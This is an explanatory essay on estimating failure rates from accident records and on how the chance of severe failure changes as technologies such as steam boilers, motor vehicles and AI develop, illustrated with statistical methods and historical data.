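# How the probability of severe failure changes as a general-purpose technology develops

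## What a failure rate is and how it is estimated from a record of accidents

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across many sectors of an economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Examples include the steam engine, the motor vehicle, the aeroplane and artificial intelligence (AI). The question here is how the chance of a severe failure, meaning one above some stated level of harm, changes as the technology develops. It could fall, because engineers and users learn from accidents, which should make each hour of use safer. But each generation of the technology also does more. Boilers run at higher pressure, aircraft carry more passengers and AI systems take on longer tasks, and a failure in a more powerful machine can do more damage. Accident records can help to show whether the chance of severe failure rises or falls, provided we are careful about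 what they count.

### Which technologies belong to the class

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in their 1995 paper *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* In 2005, Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar published *Economic Transformations*, a history that lists 24 such technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. The list includes steam engines, automobiles and airplanes but not nuclear power, though another economist, Vernon Ruttan, counted nuclear energy as general-purpose in a 2006 book on military procurement.

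*General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a later paper by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, identifies a general-purpose technology by six characteristics: it develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies; it makes further inventions possible; some of those inventions change economic, social or political life; it has no close substitutes; it has applications across most of the economy; and it starts out crude and grows more complex. A stricter definition also requires many distinct uses. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey prefer a wider one, under which a single generic use is enough if it spreads through most of the economy. The wider definition includes the motor vehicle and the aeroplane, whose only use is transport.

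The class probably has no clear boundary. Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, pointed out that the list omits the screw, which is used in almost any mechanical construction, and asked why the wheel should count if the pulley and the ball-bearing do not. Bekar and colleagues accept that the difference is one of degree. The exact boundary matters little for the study of accidents, but some of the six characteristics matter a good deal. A crude start suggests a high failure rate early on. Because the technology has many applications, people keep using it in conditions that its designers never encountered. Where there is no close substitute, people are unlikely to give the technology up after a bad accident, so they keep using it while engineers look for the cause.

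### Time, use and capability

A claim that failures become rarer "as a technology develops" requires a measure of development. Calendar time is the easiest to obtain and probably the least informative, since these technologies rarely have a definite starting date. Bekar and colleagues observe that the electronic computer was clearly not general-purpose in 1950 and clearly was in 1990, and that one can argue about when it changed. Cumulative use, such as total miles driven or flights flown, is closer to what engineers mean by experience. Capability is what the technology can do, measured in units that suit it, such as boiler pressure, vehicle speed, or the length of task that an AI system completes.

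A technology's failure rate can rise with one of these measures and fall with another. As an invented example, suppose that each doubling of cumulative use cuts the failure rate by 30%, while each doubling of capability raises it by 50%. If both double in a year, the rate rises by 5%, because 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. If use doubles twice while capability doubles once, the rate falls by about 27%. Use and capability have the same effects in both cases, but the failure rate rises over calendar time in the first and falls in the second. A finding that a technology "got safer over time" therefore doesn't show whether greater capability made it safer or more dangerous.

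### From a count of accidents to a rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. Accident registers rarely contain either number. They contain incidents that somebody noticed and wrote down, and the count of those depends on three things at once:

recorded count = exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported

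*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both warn that the number of recorded AI incidents may rise because each use has become more dangerous, because AI is used more, or because a larger share of incidents is reported.

Take a made-up transport service that carries out one million trips in its first year and three million in its second. The register holds 100 failures for the first year and 200 for the second. Counts have doubled while use has tripled, so recorded failures per million trips have dropped from 100 to 67. What happened to the actual failure rate depends on the share that people reported:

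| Share reported, first year → second | Actual failures | Failures per million trips | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% → 40% | 250 → 500 | 250 → 167 | down by a third |
| 40% → 80% | 250 → 250 | 250 → 83 | down by two thirds |
| 40% → 20% | 250 → 1,000 | 250 → 333 | up by a third |

If the share of failures that are reported stays the same, it cancels out of the comparison, so an analyst doesn't need to know it. This is why Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than levels. In the example, the real failure rate could have risen only if reporting had dropped by more than a third, and an analyst can at least consider whether a drop that large is plausible.

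Delays in reporting have the same effect as a fall in the share of accidents reported. Until the late reports arrive, the latest months of a record look safer than they were. Abraham and colleagues found a mean reporting delay of 170 days across 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on news reports.

Analysts also have to choose the unit of exposure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that dangerous failures of flight-control electronics are most likely at take-off and landing, which makes a rate per flight more sensible than a rate per hour. An emergency shutdown system in a nuclear reactor is idle most of the time, so its natural measure is the probability of failure on each demand. The choice of unit can change the trend, because if flights grow longer while the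 risk per flight stays constant, the risk per hour falls. Mengesha and colleagues want analysts to settle such matters before counting, by filling in a fixed question: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many events of this kind in this period? They recommend giving no estimate when experts cannot narrow the answer to a range within a factor of 100.

A failure rate per use also differs from the risk to a whole society. The hazard rate is the chance of failure per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. For a fleet, it equals the failure rate multiplied by the use per year, so it can rise even while each trip gets safer. Its sum over a period is the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of at least one failure in that period is 1 − e^(−H). The most quoted requirement in civil aviation is fewer than one "catastrophic failure condition" per billion hours of operation.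 Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure. This corresponds to 100 million hours in the air, which makes H equal to 0.1 and the probability 0.095. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the total hazard.

### How often and how bad

The failure rate measures how often failures happen, and severity is the harm one failure causes. Expected harm is the product of exposure, failure rate and average severity. A lower failure rate therefore reduces expected harm only if increases in exposure or average severity do not offset it.

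Suppose a technology has 100 failures a year, each of which kills one person. A redesign cuts these to 50 a year, but about once every ten years a failure now kills 1,000 people. The failure rate has roughly halved, but the expected toll has risen from 100 deaths a year to about 150, because the rare disaster adds an average of 100 deaths a year. The disaster will not occur in about nine years out of ten, so an observer who looks at one year's figures will most likely see 50 deaths and conclude that the redesign was a success.

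When a few events account for most of the total harm, the distribution of severity has a heavy tail. Its average is hard to estimate from a short record, because those events are usually missing from the record and the estimate is then too low. For the same reason, estimating the rate of severe failures requires a separate count of failures above a stated threshold. Inferring that rate from the rate of ordinary mishaps would require an argument that the two move together, and in the example they move in opposite directions.

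### What a small number of accidents can establish

Severe failures are few, so chance strongly affects the record. Statisticians usually begin by assuming that failures follow a Poisson process, which means they occur independently and at a steady rate. If k failures occur in an exposure E, the estimate of the rate is k/E. The count has a standard deviation of about √k, and when k is large, a 95% interval for the expected count is roughly k ± 1.96√k. Dividing both ends by E gives an interval for the rate.

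That shortcut is inaccurate when there are few failures. For a single failure, it would give a negative lower limit. The exact limits come from the chi-squared distribution. The lower limit is half the 2.5% point of the distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half the 97.5% point of the distribution with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom.

| Failures recorded | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper limit divided by lower |
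|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | about 220 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 1.5 |

Ten accidents thus fix the rate only to within a factor of almost four. Trends are even harder to estimate. Suppose a technology has ten severe accidents in one decade and five in the next, with equal exposure in both. If the true rate had never changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 30% of the time. A drop from 100 to 50 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

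The assumption that failures are independent is doubtful, particularly for machines that share a design. One flaw can make many of them fail together, which makes the real uncertainty wider than the table shows. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote their own versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions would fail on different occasions. The combination was more reliable than a single version, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. Teams made similar mistakes, and an input that made one version fail was likely to be difficult for the others too.

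### Records without a failure

If a failure has never happened, the estimate k/E is zero, which is not credible, but the record still gives an upper bound. In n independent trials, each with failure probability p, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is very nearly 3/n. For continuous exposure, the corresponding bound on the rate is 3/E.

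This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths in their series of endoscopic operations, and gave it for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out, at that level of confidence, a death rate above 3%, which is a good deal less comforting than "zero mortality". Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, applies the rule to proofreading: 20 pages without a typing error put the bound at 15% per page, and 200 pages put it at 1.5%. (With only 20 pages the rule is slightly off; the exact bound is 13.9%.)

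The result is a pessimistic limit, so adding several together as if they were best guesses can overstate the total risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds in such sums. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each of which has passed 1,000 separate tests without failing. The bound for each part is 0.3%, and the ten bounds add up to 3%. But if every part had a failure probability of 0.3%, the chance of a clean result in all 10,000 tests would be about 1 in 10 trillion (0.05 to the tenth power). Analyzing the tests together gives a bound of about 0.3% for the sum of the ten probabilities.

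For most purposes 3/n is good news: more clean experience gives a lower bound, in proportion. The trouble comes with the very low rates that society demands of its most dangerous machines. Littlewood and Strigini, who work on software reliability, asked how confident one may be in a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assume that the time to failure follows an exponential distribution, and they represent the observer's prior belief about the rate by a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. The probability that the program survives another t hours is then

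((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

For an observer who begins with a particular form of complete ignorance, this reduces to t₀ / (t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so an observer who has seen 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds to another 1,000, and only a 10% chance to another 9,000. To establish a median time to failure of a billion hours, the observer must see a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years for one machine. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft described earlier would need some 300 years.

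Formally, a strong prior belief can supply the confidence that testing cannot. In one of the paper's examples, the required median time to failure is a million hours and the tester is willing to run the system for a thousand. The tester would then need to have believed in the million hours more or less from the start. The paper examines possible grounds for such a belief and finds each too weak. Even if a development method has produced n successful systems in n attempts, an observer who started out ignorant should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight attempts, that is 90%, which leaves a one in ten chance that the new system falls short.

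Operating many copies of a technology for a long time can show that it is highly reliable. The switches in the Bell telephone network reportedly kept to their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. But each change to a technology interrupts its record, because a repair may introduce a new fault, and only another long period without failures can rule that out. An old version's hours of operation are evidence about a new version to the extent that the two are alike, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how alike two pieces of software are.

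Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument almost twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and judged that it still held, though some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for the older Sizewell B. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, which eases the shortage of test hours, but confidence in the results then depends on the test equipment and whether it can recognise a wrong output. They also rejected the fixed limits that others had read into their work, such as a best provable level of one failure in 10,000 demands, because the level that can be claimed depends on the system and the evidence about it.

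### The shapes a failure rate can take

With these tools one can ask what path the failure rate follows. Steady decline is the simplest candidate, and its usual mathematical form is the power-law learning curve:

rate = aN^(−b)

Here N is cumulative use, a is the failure rate when N equals one unit, and b measures how quickly the rate falls as use accumulates. The formula comes from manufacturing. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that each doubling of the total number of aircraft built cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction (Novikov, 2026, *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*). Similarly, each doubling of cumulative use multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−b). If b is 0.5, that factor is 0.71, a cut of 29%.

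The total number of failures so far is the sum of the rate over all use up to N, which for any b below 1 comes to aN^(1−b)/(1 − b). With b = 0.5 this is 2a√N, so the total never stops growing. Let a be 100 failures per million miles, with N in millions of miles:

| Cumulative use (million miles) | Failures per million miles | Total failures so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 |
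| 10,000 | 1 | 20,000 |

In the last row, the technology is a hundred times safer per mile than in the first, but it has had a hundred times as many failures. Whether yearly failures rise or fall depends on how use grows. They fall if people drive the same distance every year. If use instead grows by a constant percentage each year, yearly failures grow in proportion to √N, and they would fall only if the exponent were above 1.

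An exponent near one half fits some real failure data. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system, whose programmers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time increased from 6,380 to 74,364 units, almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure increased from 289 to 1,054, less than fourfold. Fitting a power law to those two points gives b ≈ 0.53. This is only one program and one reliability model, but Littlewood and Strigini report that they saw such diminishing returns consistently. They attribute this to differences in how often faults cause failures. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, which leaves many faults that each cause failures very rarely. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each produced an error only once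 in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Novikov reaches a similar result with a general model of learning, in which a learner meets situations at random and the failure rate is the chance that the next situation is one not yet mastered. If all situations are equally common, the rate falls exponentially. If a few are common and many are rare, with frequencies that follow a power law of exponent α, the rate falls as a power law with b = α/(α + 1). Because b is always below 1, total failures in this model grow without limit. If learners also forget, or if repairs sometimes do harm, the rate levels off above zero. Littlewood and Strigini mention evidence of this in large software systems, where after enough fixes the next one is as likely to make the system worse as better.

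Reliability engineers often use the bathtub curve, which plots the hazard rate of a single unit, such as a boiler or a car, against its age. The rate is high at first, while manufacturing defects come to light, then low and flat, and then rises again as parts wear out. A technology as a whole need not follow this curve, because owners keep replacing old units with new designs. However, a country that stops building new units and runs its existing ones for decades could see a similar late rise in its failure rate.

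The rate may also rise and then fall, if designers add power faster than anyone learns to control it and the learning later catches up. Several formal models produce this result. Abraham and colleagues describe a similar course for types of AI incident, in six phases: no evidence of occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, a persistently high level without effective safeguards, a lower level with effective safeguards, and rare, mitigated occurrence. In their account, a type of incident can return to an earlier phase when a safeguard stops working.

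The remaining pattern is a long decline followed by a sudden rise. A change of design can cause one. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a mechanical structure, where strengthening one part sometimes shifts the strain to another part that was not built to carry it. A change of use can also cause one. The learning Novikov describes requires constant conditions and an unchanging goal, but a technology that acquires a new capability meets situations in which it has no experience. In the table above, the rate after 10,000 million miles is 1 failure per million. If one mile in every hundred is now of a new kind, with a failure rate back at the starting value of 100, the overall rate almost doubles, to 1.99. Until the change, the failure record is identical to one of steady decline, so predicting the rise requires knowing what designers and users are about to change.

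## Steam boilers: more pressure, more explosions, then inspection

Soon after 1800, engineers began to run steam boilers at much higher pressure. Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch (psi) and seldom exploded, according to *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980). Richard Trevithick in Cornwall and Oliver Evans in Philadelphia then built engines that ran at 30 psi and more. By the late 1870s some ships' boilers worked at 140 psi, an MP told the House of Commons (Hansard, *Boiler Explosions Resolution*). If we measure capability by pressure, it rose more than tenfold in a century.

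In James Watt's engine, steam entered the cylinder at about the pressure of the atmosphere, and a separate condenser turned it back into water, leaving a near-vacuum on one side of the piston. The push on the other side could hardly exceed 15 psi, so a stronger engine needed a bigger cylinder. Steam at 60 psi pushes about four times as hard on the same piston. The engine also needs no condenser, which makes it small enough for a boat or a locomotive.

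Watt thought high-pressure steam too dangerous and refused to build engines for it. His concern was reasonable given the boilers of his time. The engineer Edward Marten recalled in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) that some inventors had proposed boilers with hooped wooden shells, like barrels. Making boilers fit for the new pressures took a lifetime of work, according to a history of Trevithick's engines on Grace's Guide.

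Higher pressure makes a boiler more dangerous in two ways. First, it strains the metal. In a cylindrical shell,

stress = pressure × radius / thickness

A typical Mississippi steamboat boiler was 42 inches across and made of quarter-inch iron. At 110 psi, the stress in its plates was 110 × 21 / 0.25, or 9,240 psi. If rust removed half the thickness, the stress doubled without changing the reading on the pressure gauge.

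Second, pressure stores energy. At 100 psi, the water in a boiler is about 170 °C and stays liquid only because of the pressure. When the shell splits, part of the water flashes into steam and drives the pieces apart. The handbook *Steam* cites an estimate by the engineer Robert Thurston that a plain cylindrical boiler at 100 psi holds enough energy to throw itself more than three and a half miles into the air.

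### Explosions on the western rivers

The best record with a measure of exposure comes from steamboats on the Mississippi and the rivers that feed it. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, combined corrected lists of explosions with estimates of the miles that passengers and crew travelled. Multiplying their yearly rates by the yearly mileage gives back the counts:

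| Period | Person-miles (billion) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion | Deaths per billion | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 0.4 | 17 | 88 | 38 | 196 | 5 |
| 1831–38 | 3.0 | 63 | 735 | 21 | 246 | 12 |
| 1839–45 | 5.9 | 61 | 450 | 10 | 77 | 7 |
| 1846–52 | 11.0 | 90 | 1,107 | 8.2 | 101 | 12 |
| 1853–60 | 20.8 | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 | 12 |

(The table omits 1830, the worst year in the series, because the mileage printed for it repeats the figure for 1828.)

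The number of explosions rose until mid-century, but the rate per mile was already falling, and by the 1850s it was about a seventeenth of its level in the late 1820s. An explosion killed about 12 people in the 1850s, as it had in the 1830s, so travellers were safer only because there were fewer explosions per mile.

Congress passed the first federal safety law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Several states had passed laws earlier, starting with Alabama in 1826, but those laws applied only to travel within the state (*The Future Of An Explosion*, Invention & Technology). The federal Act was also weak, because boat owners paid the inspectors $5 a visit and the law set no standard for judging a boiler. It made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid damages.

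The second Act, in 1852, created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service. Inspectors had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure. This hydrostatic test can reveal a weak boiler safely because cold water hardly expands when the metal gives way. The Act also limited working pressure to 110 psi, required a safety valve in a locked case, and let inspectors license engineers and pilots.

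### How much of the fall the law explains

The historian John Burke's 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" described the two Acts as the remedy for an unregulated system that had failed. Langlois and colleagues tested this view and agree only in part. They think boats were getting steadily safer before either law took effect, and that the second law then made them much safer.

Their main evidence is a regression of the logarithm of the explosion rate on time, the age of the fleet, crowding, and a variable that switches from 0 to 1 in 1853. The coefficient on that variable is −1.05, a 65% cut in the rate on top of the trend. They found no significant effect for the 1838 Act. The rate in the table halved after 1838, but the law is unlikely to be the cause because inspections were so perfunctory.

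As a check, Langlois and colleagues tested other years for the switch. It had no significant effect in 1848 or 1850, and a significant but weaker one in 1854 and 1856. They also projected the earlier trend forward, and their projected rates imply about 130 explosions in 1853–60, compared with the actual 47. A simple learning curve gives a similar answer. From the 1830s to 1852, the rate fell roughly with the square root of cumulative mileage. If this had continued, the rate in 1853–60 would have been about 6 explosions per billion person-miles instead of 2.3.

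Equipment improved at about the same time, which makes the law's effect hard to isolate. Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pumps that fed water to the boiler ran off the main shaft, so they stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. In the years before 1852, many owners installed a separately driven "doctor pump", which supplied water even when the boat was stopped. Glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends also spread around 1850. If this equipment explained the whole drop, a test for a change in 1850 should probably have detected some of it. But the Act covered all passenger boats at once, so there is no comparable group of uninspected boats. The law probably caused a good part of the fall after 1852 but little of the decline before it.

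The improvement also looked better in some years than in others. A man who had promoted the Act boasted in a letter to Scientific American, *The New Steamboat Law*, that no passenger had died on the Mississippi system in the Act's first seven months. The following year, 1854, explosions on the western rivers killed 114 people. In 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,000, far more than all 47 explosions in the table's last row combined. Design World attributes the disaster partly to overloading, which made the boat sway and splashed the boilers' already low water against hot metal.

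### Britain leaves inspection to the owners

British law covered boilers on passenger ships and railways by the 1850s, but an owner could put a boiler under a factory and run it however he liked. Bartrip mentions a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers with four storeys of workers above them, and minders who put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. His figures for boilers on land, as yearly averages, are these:

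| Period | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1830–39 | 4 | 8 | 1.8 |
| 1840–49 | 10 | 21 | 2.0 |
| 1850–59 | 25 | 49 | 2.0 |
| 1860–69 | 48 | 71 | 1.5 |
| 1878–85 | 41 | 41 | 1.0 |

Part of the early rise came from better records and part from more boilers. Bartrip argues that danger also rose, because deaths grew faster than the horse-power of stationary engines between about 1840 and 1869. But the horse-power estimates are uncertain, and he notes that the early ones may be too high. That would weaken his case, although he thinks it strengthens it, because with less horse-power at the start, deaths per horse-power would start higher and rise by less. Bottomley, in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, has since argued that steam was more widespread than earlier estimates implied. It is therefore uncertain whether British boilers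 became more dangerous per unit of use before 1870.

The fall in deaths after 1870 is clearer, because the use of steam kept growing. Bartrip lists several possible causes without choosing among them. Mild steel began to replace wrought iron in 1865, and builders adopted better joints and machine riveting. Medical care improved, which may explain some of the fall in deaths per explosion. Some owners had also begun to pay for inspection.

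The engineer William Fairbairn started the first inspection service, later called the Manchester Steam Users' Association, in 1855. He invited 635 steam users to join and enrolled 271, who paid a £2 entrance fee and 30 shillings per boiler each year. He wanted to prevent explosions and to remove any excuse for government inspection. The association could only give advice, and at first it paid nothing if an inspected boiler burst. Rivals soon offered insurance with inspection, and in 1864 the association had to add its own guarantee.

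Insurers had a financial reason to find faults in the boilers they inspected, but often only a small one. Many owners insured their boilers for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, to get cheap inspections, and with so little to lose, the insurer sometimes did not inspect. In 1880 Papers Past's *Steam Boilers* reported the explosion of an insured boiler in Halifax that nobody had examined from the inside for about four years.

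Parliament did not act until the Boiler Explosions Act of 1882, which required owners to report explosions and let the Board of Trade investigate them. The Act did not require inspections, and deaths had already passed their peak, so it cannot have started the decline. It did change which explosions were recorded. According to Hansard, the President of the Board of Trade told the Commons in 1895 that about one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same rate as in 1871. He admitted that his figure for the number of boilers, 150,000 to 200,000, was an assumption. These figures imply 75 to 100 explosions a year, about twice the number in the early 1880s. Much of the increase may have come from reporting, because the Act defined "boiler" broadly and an 1890 Act extended it to types it had left out.

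### Were inspected boilers safer, or just better kept?

In the Commons debate of the late 1870s, supporters of inspection had figures that looked decisive. Each year, one in 7,080 of the boilers inspected by the National Boiler Insurance Company exploded, against one in 2,000 for the whole country. The company's figure rests on only six explosions in nine years, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The 95% interval for six events is 2.2 to 13.1, which puts the company's rate between about one in 19,000 and one in 3,300, still below the national rate. The national figure also includes the inspected boilers, so the comparison understates the difference between inspected and uninspected boilers. If a fifth of all boilers were inspected, which is more than Bartrip's sources suggest, the rate for the rest was about one in 1,700, or four times the company's.

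Inspection may not have caused all of that difference. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that the owners who paid for inspection were the careful ones, whose boilers were in good order anyway. Insurers also kept risky boilers out of the inspected group. One company turned down business because the owners would not follow its recommendations. Others refused to renew policies on defective boilers, some of which stayed in use and later exploded, adding to the count for uninspected boilers.

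Some claims also left out inconvenient cases. One MP said that no boiler under the Manchester association's care had ever exploded, although the association had 3,000 boilers under inspection and had been inspecting for 14 years. By the rule of three, 42,000 boiler-years without an explosion would put the rate below one per 14,000 boiler-years. But he then limited the claim to boilers whose owners had followed the inspectors' advice. Another MP replied that the only society with a relevant record claimed, at most, to have cut explosions by about half.

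If inspection did halve the rate, selection would account for the remaining factor of two. This split is rough because it relies on figures quoted in a debate. The American Act of 1852 provides better evidence of inspection's effect, because it required passenger boats to be inspected whether or not their owners were careful. Langlois and colleagues estimate a 65% cut, which is similar in size to a halving but includes the effects of licensing and the pressure limit.

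### What inspectors did not know to look for

Inspectors can find only the faults they know how to recognise. Steam engineers had no sound theory of the engine for decades, and *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes how this held back even their attempts to save fuel. They knew that too much pressure could burst a boiler and that low water often came before an explosion, but many could not explain why. A popular theory was that steam broke down inside the boiler into hydrogen and oxygen, which then detonated, while others blamed electricity.

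The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested such ideas between 1831 and 1836, funded by what may have been the first federal research grant. Its team blew up boilers in a quarry. They showed that water did not break down into explosive gas and that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. They also found that injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, although many engineers believed it caused explosions.

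High-pressure engines had been in use for about 30 years by then, and the findings took longer still to reach the people who ran the engines. The report's separate printing was 500 copies. In 1849 the US Commissioner of Patents reprinted long extracts in a run of 10,000, which Langlois and colleagues treat as the turning point in popular understanding. Yet Marten found an English jury that accepted the exploding-gas theory in 1866, when the actual cause was a manhole that had weakened the shell.

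Marten's own list, which includes ships and locomotives, covers 1,046 explosions since 1800. He could not assign a cause to 397 of them. Of the rest, wear and corrosion caused 145, excess pressure 137, faulty construction or neglected repairs 125, collapsed internal tubes 119, and low water or scale 114. Engineers understood most of these causes by the 1860s, and Marten thought moderate care could generally prevent corrosion. By then, the main obstacle to preventing such failures was cost or neglect.

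Builders commonly made a boiler shell by overlapping the edges of the plates and riveting them together. A shell with such a lap seam is not perfectly round, so each rise in pressure bends the metal slightly at the joint. Over many years a crack can grow beneath the overlap, where an inspector cannot see it, so even a well-kept boiler could fail without warning. A report reprinted by Farm Collector describes a boiler in good condition that burst at its usual 90 psi in 1897, killing an inspector from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company who had just walked into the room.

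### From inspecting boilers to specifying them

Hartford, founded in 1866, brought the British combination of insurance and inspection to American factories. It also kept a national list of explosions, which had 170 explosions and 259 deaths for 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. The list had 198 explosions for 1887 and about one a day for 1897. The count doubled in 17 years, but we can't tell whether the rate rose without knowing how many boilers were in use. Inspectors found 8,746 defects, 681 of them apparently dangerous, according to one report printed in 1890 in Hartford's journal, The Locomotive. An actuarial paper, *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, says that inspection reduced insurers' losses relative to premiums, though in America too an insurer's customers are a selected group.

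On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Investigators blamed a hidden crack in a lap seam. Massachusetts wrote rules for boiler construction two years later, and other states began to write their own. Manufacturers faced different requirements in each state, which gave them a commercial reason to want a common standard. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued its first boiler code in 1915, and states and cities made it law over the following years.

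The code specified which materials manufacturers had to use, how thick to make the plates and how to join them, with a margin of strength several times the working pressure, so it addressed the danger before a boiler was ever inspected. Engineers often credit the code with ending the long run of explosions. It very likely helped, but steel improved in the same decades and welding replaced rivets, so a fall in explosions after 1915 would not by itself show how much the code contributed. Another article in Farm Collector explains that the code bars old lap-seam boilers from high-pressure service after 20 years, because the cracks grow slowly and only X-rays or cuts into the seam reveal them reliably.

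## Motor vehicles: safer per mile, deadlier per head, then safer by both measures

Road deaths are so common that chance hardly affects the yearly totals. American crashes killed 39,254 people in 2024, and chance alone would typically shift a count that large by about half a percent, so a change of even 2% from one year to the next is very probably real. A severe failure in this section is a crash that kills at least one person. The average fatal crash in 2024 killed 1.08 people, so counting deaths gives nearly the same trend as counting crashes, and no single disaster dominates the record as the *Sultana* did among steamboats. The trend depends far more on whether deaths are divided by miles driven or by population.

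### A century of American road deaths

The American series begins with 26 deaths in 1899, and estimates of mileage begin in 1921.

| Year | Deaths | Miles driven per head | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 510 | 24.1 | 12.2 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 2,100 | 14.0 | 29.4 |
| 1949 | 30,246 | 2,840 | 7.1 | 20.3 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4,010 | 4.9 | 19.8 |
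| 1969 | 53,543 | 5,230 | 5.0 | 26.4 |
| 1992 | 39,250 | 8,810 | 1.7 | 15.4 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 9,490 | 1.08 | 10.3 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 9,410 | 1.38 | 13.0 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 9,670 | 1.10 | 10.7 |

A mile of driving in 2025 was about 22 times less likely to kill someone than a mile in 1921. Yet the average American's chance of dying on the road was only 13% lower. A simple identity connects the two measures:

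deaths per head = deaths per mile × miles per head

Miles per head rose 19-fold over the century and cancelled most of the gain. The identity also holds for rates of change, which makes it possible to see why deaths per head rose and then fell:

| Period | Deaths per mile, yearly change | Miles per head, yearly change | Deaths per head, yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–37 | −3.3% | +9.3% | +5.6% |
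| 1937–69 | −3.1% | +2.9% | −0.3% |
| 1969–2014 | −3.4% | +1.3% | −2.1% |
| 2014–25 | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.3% |

Until 2014, driving got safer at about the same pace in every period. Deaths per head turned down because Americans stopped increasing their driving so quickly. Someone who looked only at deaths per head might conclude that the country learned to make cars safe around 1970, but the improvement per mile was by then at least half a century old. (These are averages, and they hide some setbacks. Between 1961 and 1966 the rate per mile rose by 12%.)

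The death rate fell by a steady 3% a year, but its fall per doubling of cumulative miles driven since 1921 was not constant. Each doubling went with a 23% fall between 1929 and 1969 and a 46% fall between 1969 and 2014, so a single power-law learning curve doesn't fit both periods. One plausible reason is that much of the improvement came from things that advance whether or not people drive, such as medicine.

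### Smeed's formula

In 1949 the British statistician Reuben Smeed compared road deaths in 20 countries and found that a simple formula fitted them fairly well:

deaths per vehicle = 0.0003 × (vehicles per person)^(−2/3)

Multiplying both sides by vehicles per person gives deaths per head:

deaths per person = 0.0003 × (vehicles per person)^(1/3)

The first exponent is negative and the second is positive. As a country acquires vehicles, each vehicle therefore becomes less deadly while the population as a whole loses more people:

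| Vehicles per person | Deaths per 10,000 vehicles | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 8.8 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 24 |

Australia followed the early part of this pattern. Between 1925 and 1938, its deaths per 100,000 vehicles fell from 229 to 173, while deaths per 100,000 people rose from 11.8 to 21.5. The formula gives 11.2 deaths per 100,000 people for 1925, close to the actual figure, but only 15 for 1938, a much smaller rise than the one that occurred.

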